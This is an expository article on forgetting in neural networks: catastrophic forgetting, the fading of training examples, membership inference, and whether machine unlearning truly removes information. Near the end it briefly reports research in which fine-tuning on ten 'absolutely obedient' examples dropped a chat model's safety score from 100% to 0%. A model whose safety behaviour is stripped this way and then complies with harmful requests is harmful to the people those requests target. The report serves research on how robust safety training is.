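# Four Senses of Forgetting in Machine Learning, and How to Test Whether Unlearning Removed Information

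## What it means for a neural network to forget

In machine learning, forgetting is the loss of something a model learned from data, such as a skill, a fact, or the effect of a single training example. It can be a side effect of further training, or engineers can cause it deliberately. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses this distinction to separate harmful forgetting from beneficial forgetting. Harmful forgetting removes something the model's builders wanted to keep. Beneficial forgetting protects privacy, makes room for new learning, or reduces overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and then does badly on new ones.

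Researchers use the word "forgetting" in four main ways. A model can lose an old skill when it trains on a new task. The influence of one training example can fade as training goes on. An engineer can reset some of a network's parameters to fresh values. And a developer can try to remove chosen data or knowledge from a finished model, which is called *machine unlearning*. As Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, no single definition covers all of these uses. They propose their own, based on whether a learner's predictions stay self-consistent from one update to the next. They also insist on separating forgetting from test scores, since a learner can lose knowledge with no immediate drop in performance.

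### Weights, loss, and why a fact has no address

A neural network is a long calculation, and its *weights* are the adjustable numbers in it. Large language models have billions of weights. When training ends, the weights are all that remains of the training data, because the network contains no separate store of documents. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) starts its analysis from this point.

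Training uses a measure of error called the *loss*. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives the right year a probability of 2%, the loss on that token is about 3.9, and if it gives 5%, the loss is about 3.0.

A *gradient step* changes the weights so as to lower the loss. The gradient gives, for every weight, how the loss would respond to a small change in it, and the step moves each weight a little in the helpful direction:

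w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

Here w stands for all the weights, L for the loss on a small batch of examples, and η for the step size. *Fine-tuning* continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen dataset after the main training run, called *pretraining*. Many unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning.

Training on a sentence that states a fact slightly changes a very large number of weights, each of which also helps process other text, rather than adding a separate entry for the fact. The fact could still be somewhat concentrated in one part of the network. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) reports that factual associations correspond to a localized computation in the middle layers, and introduces ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one layer.

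Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the idea that a fact has an address in the network, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They located each fact by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject's name in the prompt so that the model loses the answer, then copies internal states from an undisturbed run back into a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They then edited the facts at different layers. Edits made with the ROME method scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. Knowing where tracing placed a fact was almost no help in predicting where an edit would work. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at ROME's default layer and near zero at most layers.

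A better localization method might find more precise locations, although the result held across several methods. An edit in one place can override the model's answer while tracing still locates the fact elsewhere, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the original fact has been erased.

### Three questions about one birth year

Suppose a language model was trained on an obituary that gives 1931 as the birth year of Oda Brennick, an invented botanist. If someone claims that the model has forgotten that year, the claim could concern any of three questions.

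- Do the outputs reveal the year? This is *accessibility*: how readily the model's present answers give the information away.
- Do the weights still carry it? Whatever they carry is *residual information*, whether or not it shows.
- Did the obituary cause it? This is *data influence*, the effect of one particular document on the trained model.

The answers often differ, for example between outputs and weights. A model may fail to name 1931 when asked directly but still complete the sentence correctly when given the opening of the original obituary. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) measured this gap on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it in its original context, and as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse (from the answer back to the subject). GPT-5 and Gemini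 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without first generating intermediate reasoning. This strict test for knowing widens the gap, but the gap existed even though no one had tried to make these models forget anything.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models hold knowledge that their outputs don't show. A simple classifier was trained on the internal states of three smaller open models to predict whether a candidate answer was right. For 9% of about 1,700 questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The effect varied greatly by model. Measured with the classifier, internal knowledge exceeded what the outputs expressed by 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

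A model can also give an answer that its weights don't hold. If the prompt includes the obituary, a model whose weights hold nothing about Brennick will still answer 1931. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that controlling what a system says therefore requires filters as well as unlearning, since even after perfect unlearning a model can use the knowledge once someone supplies it again. This can also mislead a tester, because a prompt may supply the answer it was meant to elicit.

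Removing a document's influence from a model's weights is different from removing a fact the document states. Suppose the developer retrains without the obituary, but an alumni magazine in the remaining data also gives Brennick's birth year. The obituary's influence is gone, but 1931 is still in the weights. The same could happen if the magazine said only that "Brennick turned forty in 1971". *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes a method that searches a model for such supporting facts so that unlearning can remove them too. The reverse case is just as ordinary, since the obituary may have improved the model's grasp of botanical vocabulary without the model retaining the year. *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (2025) treats data and knowledge as separate targets of unlearning, and favours knowledge partly because that is closer to how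 people forget. At best, this analogy is a motive for targeting knowledge. The right target depends on whether the complaint is about a document or a fact.

A language model can also complete a passage word for word without having trained on an exact copy of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could finish word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of them. With stricter filters, which also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Near-copies and shorter overlaps therefore explain most of the 40%, and some passages were simply predictable, such as counting sequences.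 *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the design on OLMo-2-1B, notes that many of the memorized texts are software licences and other boilerplate. A birth year is harder to predict than a licence, but a correct completion still doesn't establish that the model learned it from any particular document.

### Removal as a condition on the weights

*Suppression* makes information less accessible but leaves it in the weights, whereas *removal* means the weights no longer carry it. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts unlearning methods by which of the two they aim for, and discusses recent findings that many methods designed for removal may only suppress. Determining whether a method removed information or only suppressed it requires a definition of removal that doesn't refer to the model's outputs.

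Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, supply one. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after training, and U the unlearning procedure, so that U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning. The procedure has fully removed the information if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The symbol I stands for *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Deeb and Roger use the example of the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different, though they may still differ because of randomness in training.

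In a thought experiment, an experimenter tosses a fair coin before training to set Brennick's birth year, 1931 for heads and 1932 for tails, and makes every training document consistent with the result. The experimenter trains the model, applies U, and gives the weights to an analyst who has not seen the toss. This is repeated many times with new tosses. In each run, the analyst starts with one bit of uncertainty about the year. If the weights always allow the analyst to identify the year, they carry the full bit. If the analyst is right in three runs out of four, with errors equally common in both directions, the weights carry at least 0.19 bits. If they carry zero bits, heads and tails produce the same distribution of weights, and no analyst can do better than guessing.

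This condition is demanding because it ignores how hard the information is to recover. A year still counts as present even if it survives only in a scrambled form that nobody can decode. Deeb and Roger concede that making information hard enough to reach could in principle be sufficient for safety. They also restrict the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess, because general knowledge of history narrows down most dates. The equation covers only what the model must forget, so setting every weight to zero would satisfy it while destroying the model.

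The coin example also shows why nobody can measure mutual information from one finished model. Mutual information describes how two things vary together across possible trainings, including trainings in which the answer was different. Brennick has one birth year and the model has one set of weights, so nothing varies. Achille and colleagues note that Shannon information, the family to which mutual information belongs, cannot be computed from a single dataset. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) faces the same problem with a single trained model and instead uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of an object, which is defined for a single object. According to Achille and colleagues, however, Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed in practice for modern networks. Rerunning a large model's pretraining for hundreds of coin tosses is also impractical. Practical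 tests therefore have to use substitutes, such as checking how many of a large set of unrelated facts an attacker can recover from one model.

### The never-exposed model and relearning

The most useful comparison is with a model that never learned the information. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the standard setup in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. The *forget set* is the data to be removed, and the *retain set* is the rest of the training data. The *base model* has learned both, and unlearning turns it into the *unlearned model*. A *never-exposed model*, which Feng and colleagues call the retain model, is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Ren and colleagues consider it the ideal that unlearning tries to approximate.

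A never-exposed model provides a baseline for answering without the information. When asked for Brennick's birth year, it will guess, and it will occasionally guess 1931. An unlearned model that names every year of the decade except 1931 scores worse on an accuracy test, but its answers reveal the year. Unlearning therefore should not aim for the lowest possible score on the forget set. If the retain set contains the sentence about her fortieth birthday, however, the never-exposed model may also infer the year, and matching it no longer shows that the weights are free of the information. The comparison also requires a full training run, which few people can afford for a large model.

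*Relearning* means further training a model that seems to have forgotten something, to see how fast or how fully the lost performance returns. If the model relearns Brennick's year with less training than a never-exposed model needs to learn it, some of that information probably survived. The reduction in training is called *savings*. This inference holds only if the relearning data did not teach the answer again, and Feng and colleagues show that this condition is easy to violate by mistake.

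### The four senses compared

These terms let us compare the four uses of "forgetting". A developer worried about a lost skill mostly wants to know whether the model can still perform it, so accessibility is the natural measure. Privacy and unlearning raise the other two questions. The entries under "What usually stays" are tendencies, and individual cases vary a lot.

| Sense | What triggers it | Intended? | What is supposed to go | What usually stays | What counts as success |
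|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | Training moves on to a new task or new data | No | Nothing | Often part of the old solution, no longer in use | Old skills survive the new training |
| Fading of single examples | Further training on other examples | Usually not, though it can help privacy | Nothing by design; for privacy, signs that the example was in the data | Whatever the example had in common with the rest of the data | For privacy: an outsider cannot tell that the model trained on the example |
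| Deliberate reset | An engineer overwrites some weights with fresh values | Yes | Learned settings that get in the way of further learning | The weights outside the reset | The model learns or generalizes better afterwards |
| Machine unlearning | A deletion request, or a decision that the model should not hold certain knowledge | Yes | The influence of the forget set, or the knowledge in it | Often the information itself, in less accessible form | For suppression, outputs that no longer reveal it; for removal, weights that no longer carry it; in both cases the retain set stays intact |

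## Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is a drop in a model's performance on earlier material caused by training on later material. Trainers usually discover it by retesting the model on the earlier material.

### The first experiments

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), when psychologists were using small neural networks to model human memory. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit additions that include a one (1 + 1 through 1 + 9, and 2 + 1 through 9 + 1) until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 that include a two. After one training trial on the second set, the network no longer answered the first set properly, and its outputs often resembled a wrong number more closely than the right one. It got worse even at 1 + 2 and 2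 + 1, which were in both sets.

McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment copied a 1959 study in which people learned one list of pairs and then a second list that matched the same cues with new partners. People retained about half of the first list after practicing the second, but the network retained almost none of it after the same amount of practice. When McCloskey and Cohen mixed the two lists in one training run, the network learned both without trouble, so the damage came from the order of training and not from a lack of capacity. They also tried adding hidden units, changing the step size, overtraining on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these changes reduced the forgetting enough.

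Roger Ratcliff's *Connectionist Models of Recognition Memory* (1990) extended the result to recognition, where a network has to tell items it has studied from items it hasn't. He presented the items in sequence, and one trial with new material was enough to damage the network's memory of well-learned items, in both small and large networks. His networks also got worse at telling studied items from unstudied ones as they learned more, whereas people get better at this.

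### How one task overwrites another

Suppose a network has learned task A and now takes one gradient step on task B. To a first approximation, the loss on A changes by

ΔL_A ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

The dot stands for the *inner product*, which is calculated by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. If it is positive, a small training step on B also lowers the loss on A. If it is negative, the step raises the loss on A. If it is zero, the step leaves that loss almost unchanged.

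A model with two weights is enough to show this. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Task A has input (1, 1) and target 1, and task B has input (1, 0) and target 0. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is the error times the input. Both weights start at zero.

Training on A raises both weights equally, because A's two inputs are equal, and ends at (0.5, 0.5), where the output on A is 1. Training on B then changes only the first weight, because B's second input is 0, and ends at (0, 0.5). This lowers the output on A from 1 to 0.5.

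At (0.5, 0.5) the error on A is zero, so its gradient is also zero, and the formula predicts no harm from a tiny step. A step on B with η = 0.2 moves the weights to (0.4, 0.5) and the output on A to 0.9. The gradient for A is now (−0.1, −0.1) and the gradient for B is (0.4, 0). Their inner product is −0.04, so further training on B raises the loss on A. This happens because the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) overlap, with an inner product of 1. If B's input had been (1, −1), the inner product would have been zero, and training on B to any target would have left the output on A at exactly 1.

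Training on B overwrote the first weight, which had supplied half of A's answer, and left the second unchanged. The two tasks are compatible, since the weights (0, 1) solve both, and training on both together would produce those weights.

An analyst who knows the training procedure can also recover A's target exactly from the surviving weight, which is always half the target. If the target had been 3, training on A would have produced (1.5, 1.5), and training on B would have left (0, 1.5). By Deeb and Roger's condition, which requires zero mutual information between the weights and the answer, training on B has removed nothing, even though the output is now half the target.

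### Four measures that disagree

Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, compared four existing measures of catastrophic forgetting:

- **Retention** is performance on the first task after the network has mastered the second.
- **Relearning** is how much faster the network masters the first task the second time around. Hetherington and Seidenberg used it in 1989 and found milder forgetting than McCloskey and Cohen had.
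- **Activation overlap** is the degree to which two examples activate the same hidden units. For examples a and b it is (1/n) Σ g_i(a) g_i(b), where g_i is the activation of hidden unit i and n is the number of units.
- **Pairwise interference** is the change in the error on example a after one update on example b, or J(θ_{t+1}; a) − J(θ_t; a). The inner product of gradients approximates this quantity for small steps.

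They applied the measures to small networks on four problems. Two were image tasks, one with four handwritten digits from MNIST and one with four kinds of clothing from Fashion MNIST. The network trained on two of the classes, then on the other two, then on each pair again, and moved on whenever its running accuracy had stayed at 90% for five steps. The other two were reinforcement learning problems, Mountain Car and Acrobot, in which the network estimated how long a simulated car or pendulum would take to reach its goal. These have no separate tasks to master, so only the overlap and interference measures apply.

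On each problem, Ashley and colleagues compared four *optimizers*, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. SGD is the plain gradient step. Momentum carries over part of the previous steps, RMSProp scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, and Adam combines the two. On the digits, the optimizers ranked as follows, with 1 meaning the least forgetting:

| Measure | Adam | Momentum | RMSProp | SGD |
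|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 3 (tie) | 3 (tie) | 1 | 2 |
| Relearning | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Activation overlap | 4 | 1 (tie) | 3 | 1 (tie) |
| Pairwise interference | 3 (tie) | 3 (tie) | 2 | 1 |

Adam does badly throughout, but the ranking of the other three optimizers changes. RMSProp retained the most despite having the second-highest overlap, which counts against an older theory that overlap alone causes forgetting. The ranking also depends on the problem. On Mountain Car, Adam ranked joint first and SGD last on pairwise interference.

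Ashley and colleagues advise against using Adam where forgetting is a concern. Their networks had one or two hidden layers, so this advice may not apply to language models. Their more useful result is that measures of forgetting disagreed, which led them to recommend reporting retention and relearning together.

The clothing task shows why one number is not enough to measure forgetting. Accuracy on the first two classes fell below 0.1% with every optimizer, although random guessing among four labels would score 25%. The networks had evidently stopped predicting the first two labels, which a change near the output can cause regardless of what happens in the layers below. All four optimizers also needed more steps to learn these classes the second time than the first. This doesn't establish that the networks had lost everything about them, because the second attempt started from weights that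 had just been fitted to other labels.

### Looking beneath the output

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations while the network is left unchanged. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) defines *representation forgetting* as the drop in a probe's test accuracy on an old task after the network learns a new one. To measure it, researchers train one probe on the old task's data before the network learns the new task, train a fresh probe on the same data afterward, and compare their accuracy.

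If the network's accuracy on the old classes collapses but the probe's accuracy holds, the activations still separate those classes, but the output layer no longer uses that separation. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) cites both this work and an earlier study by Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021) as showing that changes in internal representations and losses in behaviour need not occur together.

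However, a fresh probe is trained on the old labels, so it may separate cats from lorries fairly well using features the network would have had without learning the old task. Its score is therefore evidence of surviving knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds the score of a probe trained on a network that never saw that task.

*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) examines image classifiers that learned two tasks in sequence. Probes for the first task became less accurate after the classifiers learned the second. A linear transformation that realigned the network's features restored most of the lost accuracy, which means that much of the damage was a shift in how the network encoded the classes. But the recovery was incomplete for all but one of the training strategies compared, which suggests that some of the information was gone.

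### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model that fails at an old task has lost the facts or only the habit of using them. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with six attributes such as birthday and employer. They then trained it to answer questions about the same people (Task 0), which taught it the question format but no new facts. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people (Task 1).

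Within 150 steps of training on Task 1, accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the model still held the Task 0 facts, Zheng and colleagues copied it at many points in training, trained each copy briefly on half of the Task 0 data, and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the facts in the second half would have scored close to zero. Recovered accuracy stayed near 100% throughout the 150-step drop and was still 96% at the end of Task 1. The original accuracy measure scored only the first token of each answer, while the recovery measure required the whole answer to match. Because the recovery measure was stricter, the difference in scoring doesn't weaken the result.

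Zheng and colleagues call this *spurious forgetting* and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. Their measurements of the weights support this. The first 150 steps of Task 1 changed the weights along nearly the same directions as Task 0 training had, effectively undoing that training. Later steps moved the weights in different directions, most clearly in the layers nearest the input.

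Freezing the bottom layers raised final Task 0 accuracy from 11% to 44%. Mixing in 20% of the old data, a method called *replay*, raised it to 77%. Alignment is still only inferred from the recovery, because it was not measured separately.

### Recovery without the old data

Performance can also return when training never revisits the old material. In the *stability gap*, performance drops sharply at the start of new training, then partly recovers. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars named this pattern in 2023 in a setting that included some replay, but later experiments also found it without replay.

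Zhou found that a model's memory of single facts can weaken and then recover without replay. Qwen2.5-1.5B first learned invented facts, such as that the element of "Myrorak" is zoridium, and then trained on a stream of about 3,000 other new facts. A comparison model had seen the same names and answers but never the statements that linked them. After about 100 steps of the stream, the first model's odds of favouring the right answer were only about 1.5 times the comparison model's. By step 250, they were 3 to 4.5 times as high. Zhou's first, coarser set of checkpoints missed the low point, so a tester who measures only once can easily misjudge how much is left.

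In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for catastrophic forgetting. They pretrained a small language model on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B, and gave each group a separate set of possible answers. For example, the cities in A's biographies never appeared in B's. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers came only from B's set. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly returned as it learned them, and then slowly declined. Recall of B stayed mostly intact. When the new answers came from both sets, recall of A and B declined slowly together, with no collapse.

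The explanation is again an overlap between inputs. In a simplified version of the model, a vector represents each fact's question:

k_i = √α μ + √(1−α) e_i

All questions share μ, which stands for common wording such as "The hometown of … is", while e_i is specific to one person. The parameter α sets how much the questions have in common, and the inner product of two different questions is close to α. Training on the new facts therefore moves the model's internal states for all the old facts by roughly the same amount in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. This shift favours the new answers over A's. But the internal states for the old facts keep nearly the same positions relative to one another, so the information that distinguishes those facts survives.

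Recall comes back because of normalization, which rescales each internal state to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, the part specific to each fact has to shrink. This does no harm until the model learns about the new people individually. The shift then starts to obscure their facts too, so further training reverses it, and A's facts become readable again.

Palit and colleagues tested this by subtracting the common shift from the trained model's output scores. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They trace this decline to changes specific to each fact that build up and don't reverse. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text, and then removed the strongest direction from each weight update. This restored most of the old facts the model had stopped recalling, whereas removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing.

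Continued training alone did not always reverse the collapse. Recall of the old facts returned when the new facts were about invented people. When they were about real products, whose type is a clue to their manufacturer, recall kept falling because the common shift continued to help with the new answers. Palit and colleagues studied only one pretrained model, and they expect this recovery to be weaker on real data.

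### Facts written one after another

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one at a time. One fact described a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they used either the same statement in two fixed formats or 24 varied examples, such as paraphrases and question–answer pairs. After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, while the model trained on varied examples answered 46%. With a second set of facts, the scores were 3% and 37%.

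A further experiment varied how the model was trained on an old fact independently of how it was trained on later facts. Accuracy on the old fact was 8–9% after training on ten later facts in repeated form, and 44–48% after training on ten in varied form. How the model had first learned the old fact made no clear difference. Repeating one sentence also moves the weights further than varied training does, so larger updates may explain part of the effect.

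O'Neill and colleagues then examined 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements. They measured the probability the model assigned to the original statement. Learning the fact had raised the logarithm of this probability, and a median of 69% of that increase remained. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact, which suggests that newer facts were displacing older ones when the model answered.

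This evidence for survival is indirect, as they acknowledge, because they did not show that anyone could recover the answers. A sentence may also remain probable partly because training has made sentences of that kind more probable in general. Some of the failures could reflect general damage, because after training on twenty facts in varied form, the model's average score on an unrelated set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions had fallen from 81% to 62%.

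### Why it gives no assurance of deletion

A developer can't control what a model forgets when it trains on other text, and so can't aim that process at a single fact such as Oda Brennick's birth year. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open models, with up to 80 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning on mixtures of general and legal or medical data, and found losses that nobody had chosen. After legal training, one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about the same as before on a standard knowledge test, but its performance across languages dropped by 16%. Llama models that trained on example answers lost up to 29% across languages and wrote much shorter responses.

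Further training can also reverse the losses. In the same study, the Llama models' responses covered 14% less of the relevant content after training on example answers. A second round of training, on pairs of better and worse answers, raised coverage to about 5% above its original level. Thede and colleagues measured only behaviour, so the second round may have retaught some of what was lost.

A safety experiment by Zheng and colleagues is harder to explain that way. Llama-2-7B-Chat initially resisted every harmful request in their test. Training it on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, none of them from the original safety data, then raised the score to about 99%. Ten refusals seem too few to reteach from scratch what the model had learned from over 100,000 safety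 examples.

Some facts do erode for good, and Brennick's birth year might be one of them, but a wrong answer alone wouldn't establish that.

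## How single training examples fade

Within one training run, the detectable influence of a single example can decline after the model last trains on it, even as the model gets better at the task as a whole. This unintended decline is called *transience*. It is narrower than catastrophic forgetting, which concerns a whole task or body of material. Transience concerns questions such as whether anyone could still tell that Oda Brennick's obituary was in the training data.

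Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* that a model may still carry detectable traces of individual examples after its accuracy on that kind of data has dropped. A model may also lose the specifics of individual examples but stay accurate because it has kept the general pattern.

### Forgetting events

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted *forgetting events*, in which a classifier labels an example correctly at one training step and wrongly at the next. Their counts are lower bounds because they checked each example only when it came up in a training batch. Checking every example after every step would have taken too much computation.

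In all five of Toneva and colleagues' training runs, the network learned 91.7% of the MNIST digits and never forgot them afterwards. The figure was 75.3% when the digits' pixels were scrambled and 31.3% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The number of forgetting events per example had a correlation of 89% between runs, so it mostly reflects the example rather than chance. The photographs with the most forgetting events tended to look unusual for their class. When the researchers gave 20% of the photographs random labels, those photographs had the most forgetting events, and the network either forgot each one at least once or never learned it.

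They also split 10,000 photographs at random into two halves and trained on each half in turn. The network lost some accuracy on one half while it trained on the other, even though both halves were the same kind of data, so this kind of forgetting doesn't require a change of task.

A forgetting event is still only a change in an output, so questions about privacy need a measurement aimed at the training data itself.

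### Membership inference, step by step

*Membership inference* is an attempt to determine whether a given example was in a model's training data. To test this for Brennick's obituary, a tester must already have the text and be able to get the probabilities the model assigns to it.

The tester first computes the model's average loss on the obituary, say 2.1. Training on a text lowers the loss on it, so a low loss is evidence that the model trained on it. But any competent model will have a low loss on a formulaic obituary, so the tester also computes the losses of several models that never trained on it. If their losses fall between 2.0 and 2.3, a loss of 2.1 is unremarkable. If they fall between 2.8 and 3.1, the model probably trained on the obituary or on something very close to it. Finally, the tester chooses a cutoff, which determines how often the test will wrongly flag a model that never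 trained on the text.

Early versions of the attack used one cutoff for all examples. Jagielski and colleagues calibrate the score for each example because examples vary widely in difficulty. For classifiers, they allow a false positive rate of 10%, which means the attack wrongly flags one in ten non-members. They report *precision*, the share of flagged examples that were members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, guessing gives a precision of 50%.

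For models that produce text, they use *canaries*, which are random sequences that the experimenter plants in the training data. The experimenter ranks the planted sequence by its loss among all the sequences that could have been planted instead, and computes its *exposure*:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

Among 1,024 candidates, a canary with the lowest loss has an exposure of 10. One ranked 512th, in the middle, has an exposure of 1, roughly what an unplanted sequence would get.

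### Fading in image, speech and language models

Jagielski and colleagues use these attacks to define forgetting. An example is forgotten to degree α after k steps if a chosen attack, run k steps after the model last trained on the example, has a success rate of at most α. To measure this, they train two models on the same data but add a few extra examples for one of them. They then continue training both on the ordinary data and test at intervals whether the attack can identify which model was trained on the extra examples.

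| Model | Extra examples | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet) | One batch of images, 10 times in a row | Precision of 100% | About 65% after 10 epochs, or some 50,000 steps |
| Speech recognizer (Conformer, trained on LibriSpeech) | Random word sequences in a synthetic voice, 20 copies each | Exposure of 14.0 | 5.6 after 10,000 steps, about 2 after 50,000 |
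| Language model (110 million parameters, trained on web text) | Random tokens, 1 to 100 copies each | Exposure of about 2 | About 1 within 10,000 steps |

An epoch is one pass over the training data. The fall from 14.0 to 5.6 means that the speech canaries became about 330 times harder to guess. The image result is less reassuring than it looks, because a precision of 65% at a false positive rate of 10% means that the attack still catches about 19% of the members, nearly twice what guessing would catch. But the tester had an unusual advantage, a copy of the model from just before the extra images were added.

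The language result is the weakest of the three. An exposure of 2 means a canary ranks only in the top quarter of the candidates, so the model had memorized little that it could then forget. The model was also very small by today's standards, and larger models generally memorize more.

The image classifier's accuracy on difficult extra images levelled off within about 20,000 steps. Accuracy alone would have suggested that it had forgotten them completely, but the attack's precision was still about 70%.

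### Copies, unusual examples and timing

Repetition slows fading a lot. Images that the classifier trained on ten times in a row took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70% precision, while images it trained on once were below that level 200 steps after insertion. The speech and language canaries showed the same pattern.

Difficult images, on which a fully trained model has a high loss, also stay detectable for longer. This is compatible with Toneva and colleagues' finding that unusual images have the most forgetting events, although the two results seem almost opposite. Other images do little to support the right answer on an unusual one, so the network loses that answer easily. For the same reason, a model never trained on the image would do badly on it, so even a small leftover effect of training stands out. Mislabelled images may be a separate case. The survey *Memorization in deep learning*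 (2024) cites Maini and colleagues (2022), who found that classifiers forget mislabelled examples quickly during fine-tuning but atypical ones slowly.

All these curves show an example's influence declining with time since the last exposure. The evidence is mixed on whether examples seen early in the run fade faster than those seen later. In the image classifier, examples from epoch 20 faded sooner than later ones, but there was little difference between epochs 40 and 80. In the language model, Jagielski and colleagues found no clear trend.

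Changes in step size mattered more. The image classifier's step size dropped to a tenth of its previous value at epoch 60. Images inserted just before the drop stayed detectable much longer than images inserted just after it, because their updates were ten times as large as the later updates that obscured them.

### Why randomness matters

Jagielski and colleagues also trained a classifier on Fashion MNIST in a fixed order and gave the tester the full training set and that order. The tester could then rerun the training with and without a given example and see which result matched the real model. For examples inserted in epoch 5, this test was still 97% accurate after 95 epochs, so the classifier had forgotten hardly anything that a tester with this much knowledge could detect. The researchers expect that the errors came from small unpredictable differences in graphics processors' arithmetic.

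The reason is visible in the simplest learner they study, which estimates the average of a stream of numbers. After seeing a number x, it changes its estimate θ to

θ_new = (1 − 2η)θ + 2ηx

With η = 0.05, each step keeps 90% of the old estimate and adds 10% of the new number. Suppose two runs start from the same estimate, and the first number is 10 in one run and 0 in the other. After that step, their estimates differ by 1. If every later number is the same in both runs, the gap shrinks by a tenth at each step, to 0.35 after ten more steps and 0.005 after fifty. The gap never reaches zero, so a tester who can replay the stream exactly can always tell the runs apart.

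Now suppose the tester knows only that the later numbers are random, with a standard deviation of 1. After ten steps, their randomness gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.21, so the gap of 0.35 is still noticeable. After fifty steps, the standard deviation is 0.23, and the gap of 0.005 is too small to notice. The first number affects the estimate just as much as it did when the tester knew the later numbers, but this tester can't separate its effect from theirs after fifty steps.

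Jagielski and colleagues prove more generally that when later examples are random draws from a normal distribution, the difference between the two distributions of estimates shrinks at least as fast as 1/k, where k is the number of steps. This kind of forgetting therefore always depends on what the tester doesn't know. An outsider rarely knows the order of the training data, but the developer may have a complete log of it.

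### How facts fade during pretraining

Results from experiments with random strings may not hold for facts. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) added 120 invented passages to the training data as they continued pretraining OLMo, an open language model, at sizes of one and seven billion parameters. One passage described the fortieth government of Mars. The model saw each passage either once or ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps. Repeated passages were either identical or reworded each time.

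They then tracked the log probability ℓ that the model gave to key phrases, and defined *retainability* as the share of the original gain that was left:

R(t) = (ℓ after t further steps − ℓ before the first insertion) / (ℓ at its peak − ℓ before the first insertion)

Each time the model saw a passage, the log probability jumped within a few steps and then sank again. R, the share of this gain that remained, fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of t, so the loss slowed over time. In the seven-billion-parameter model, at a checkpoint midway through the tested range, each tenfold increase in steps reduced R by about 25 percentage points for repeated passages and 21 for reworded ones. These numbers assume a base-10 logarithm, which the paper's other figures imply. Ten identical copies produced a larger gain than ten rewordings, but the gain faded faster, and the two ended at about the same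 level.

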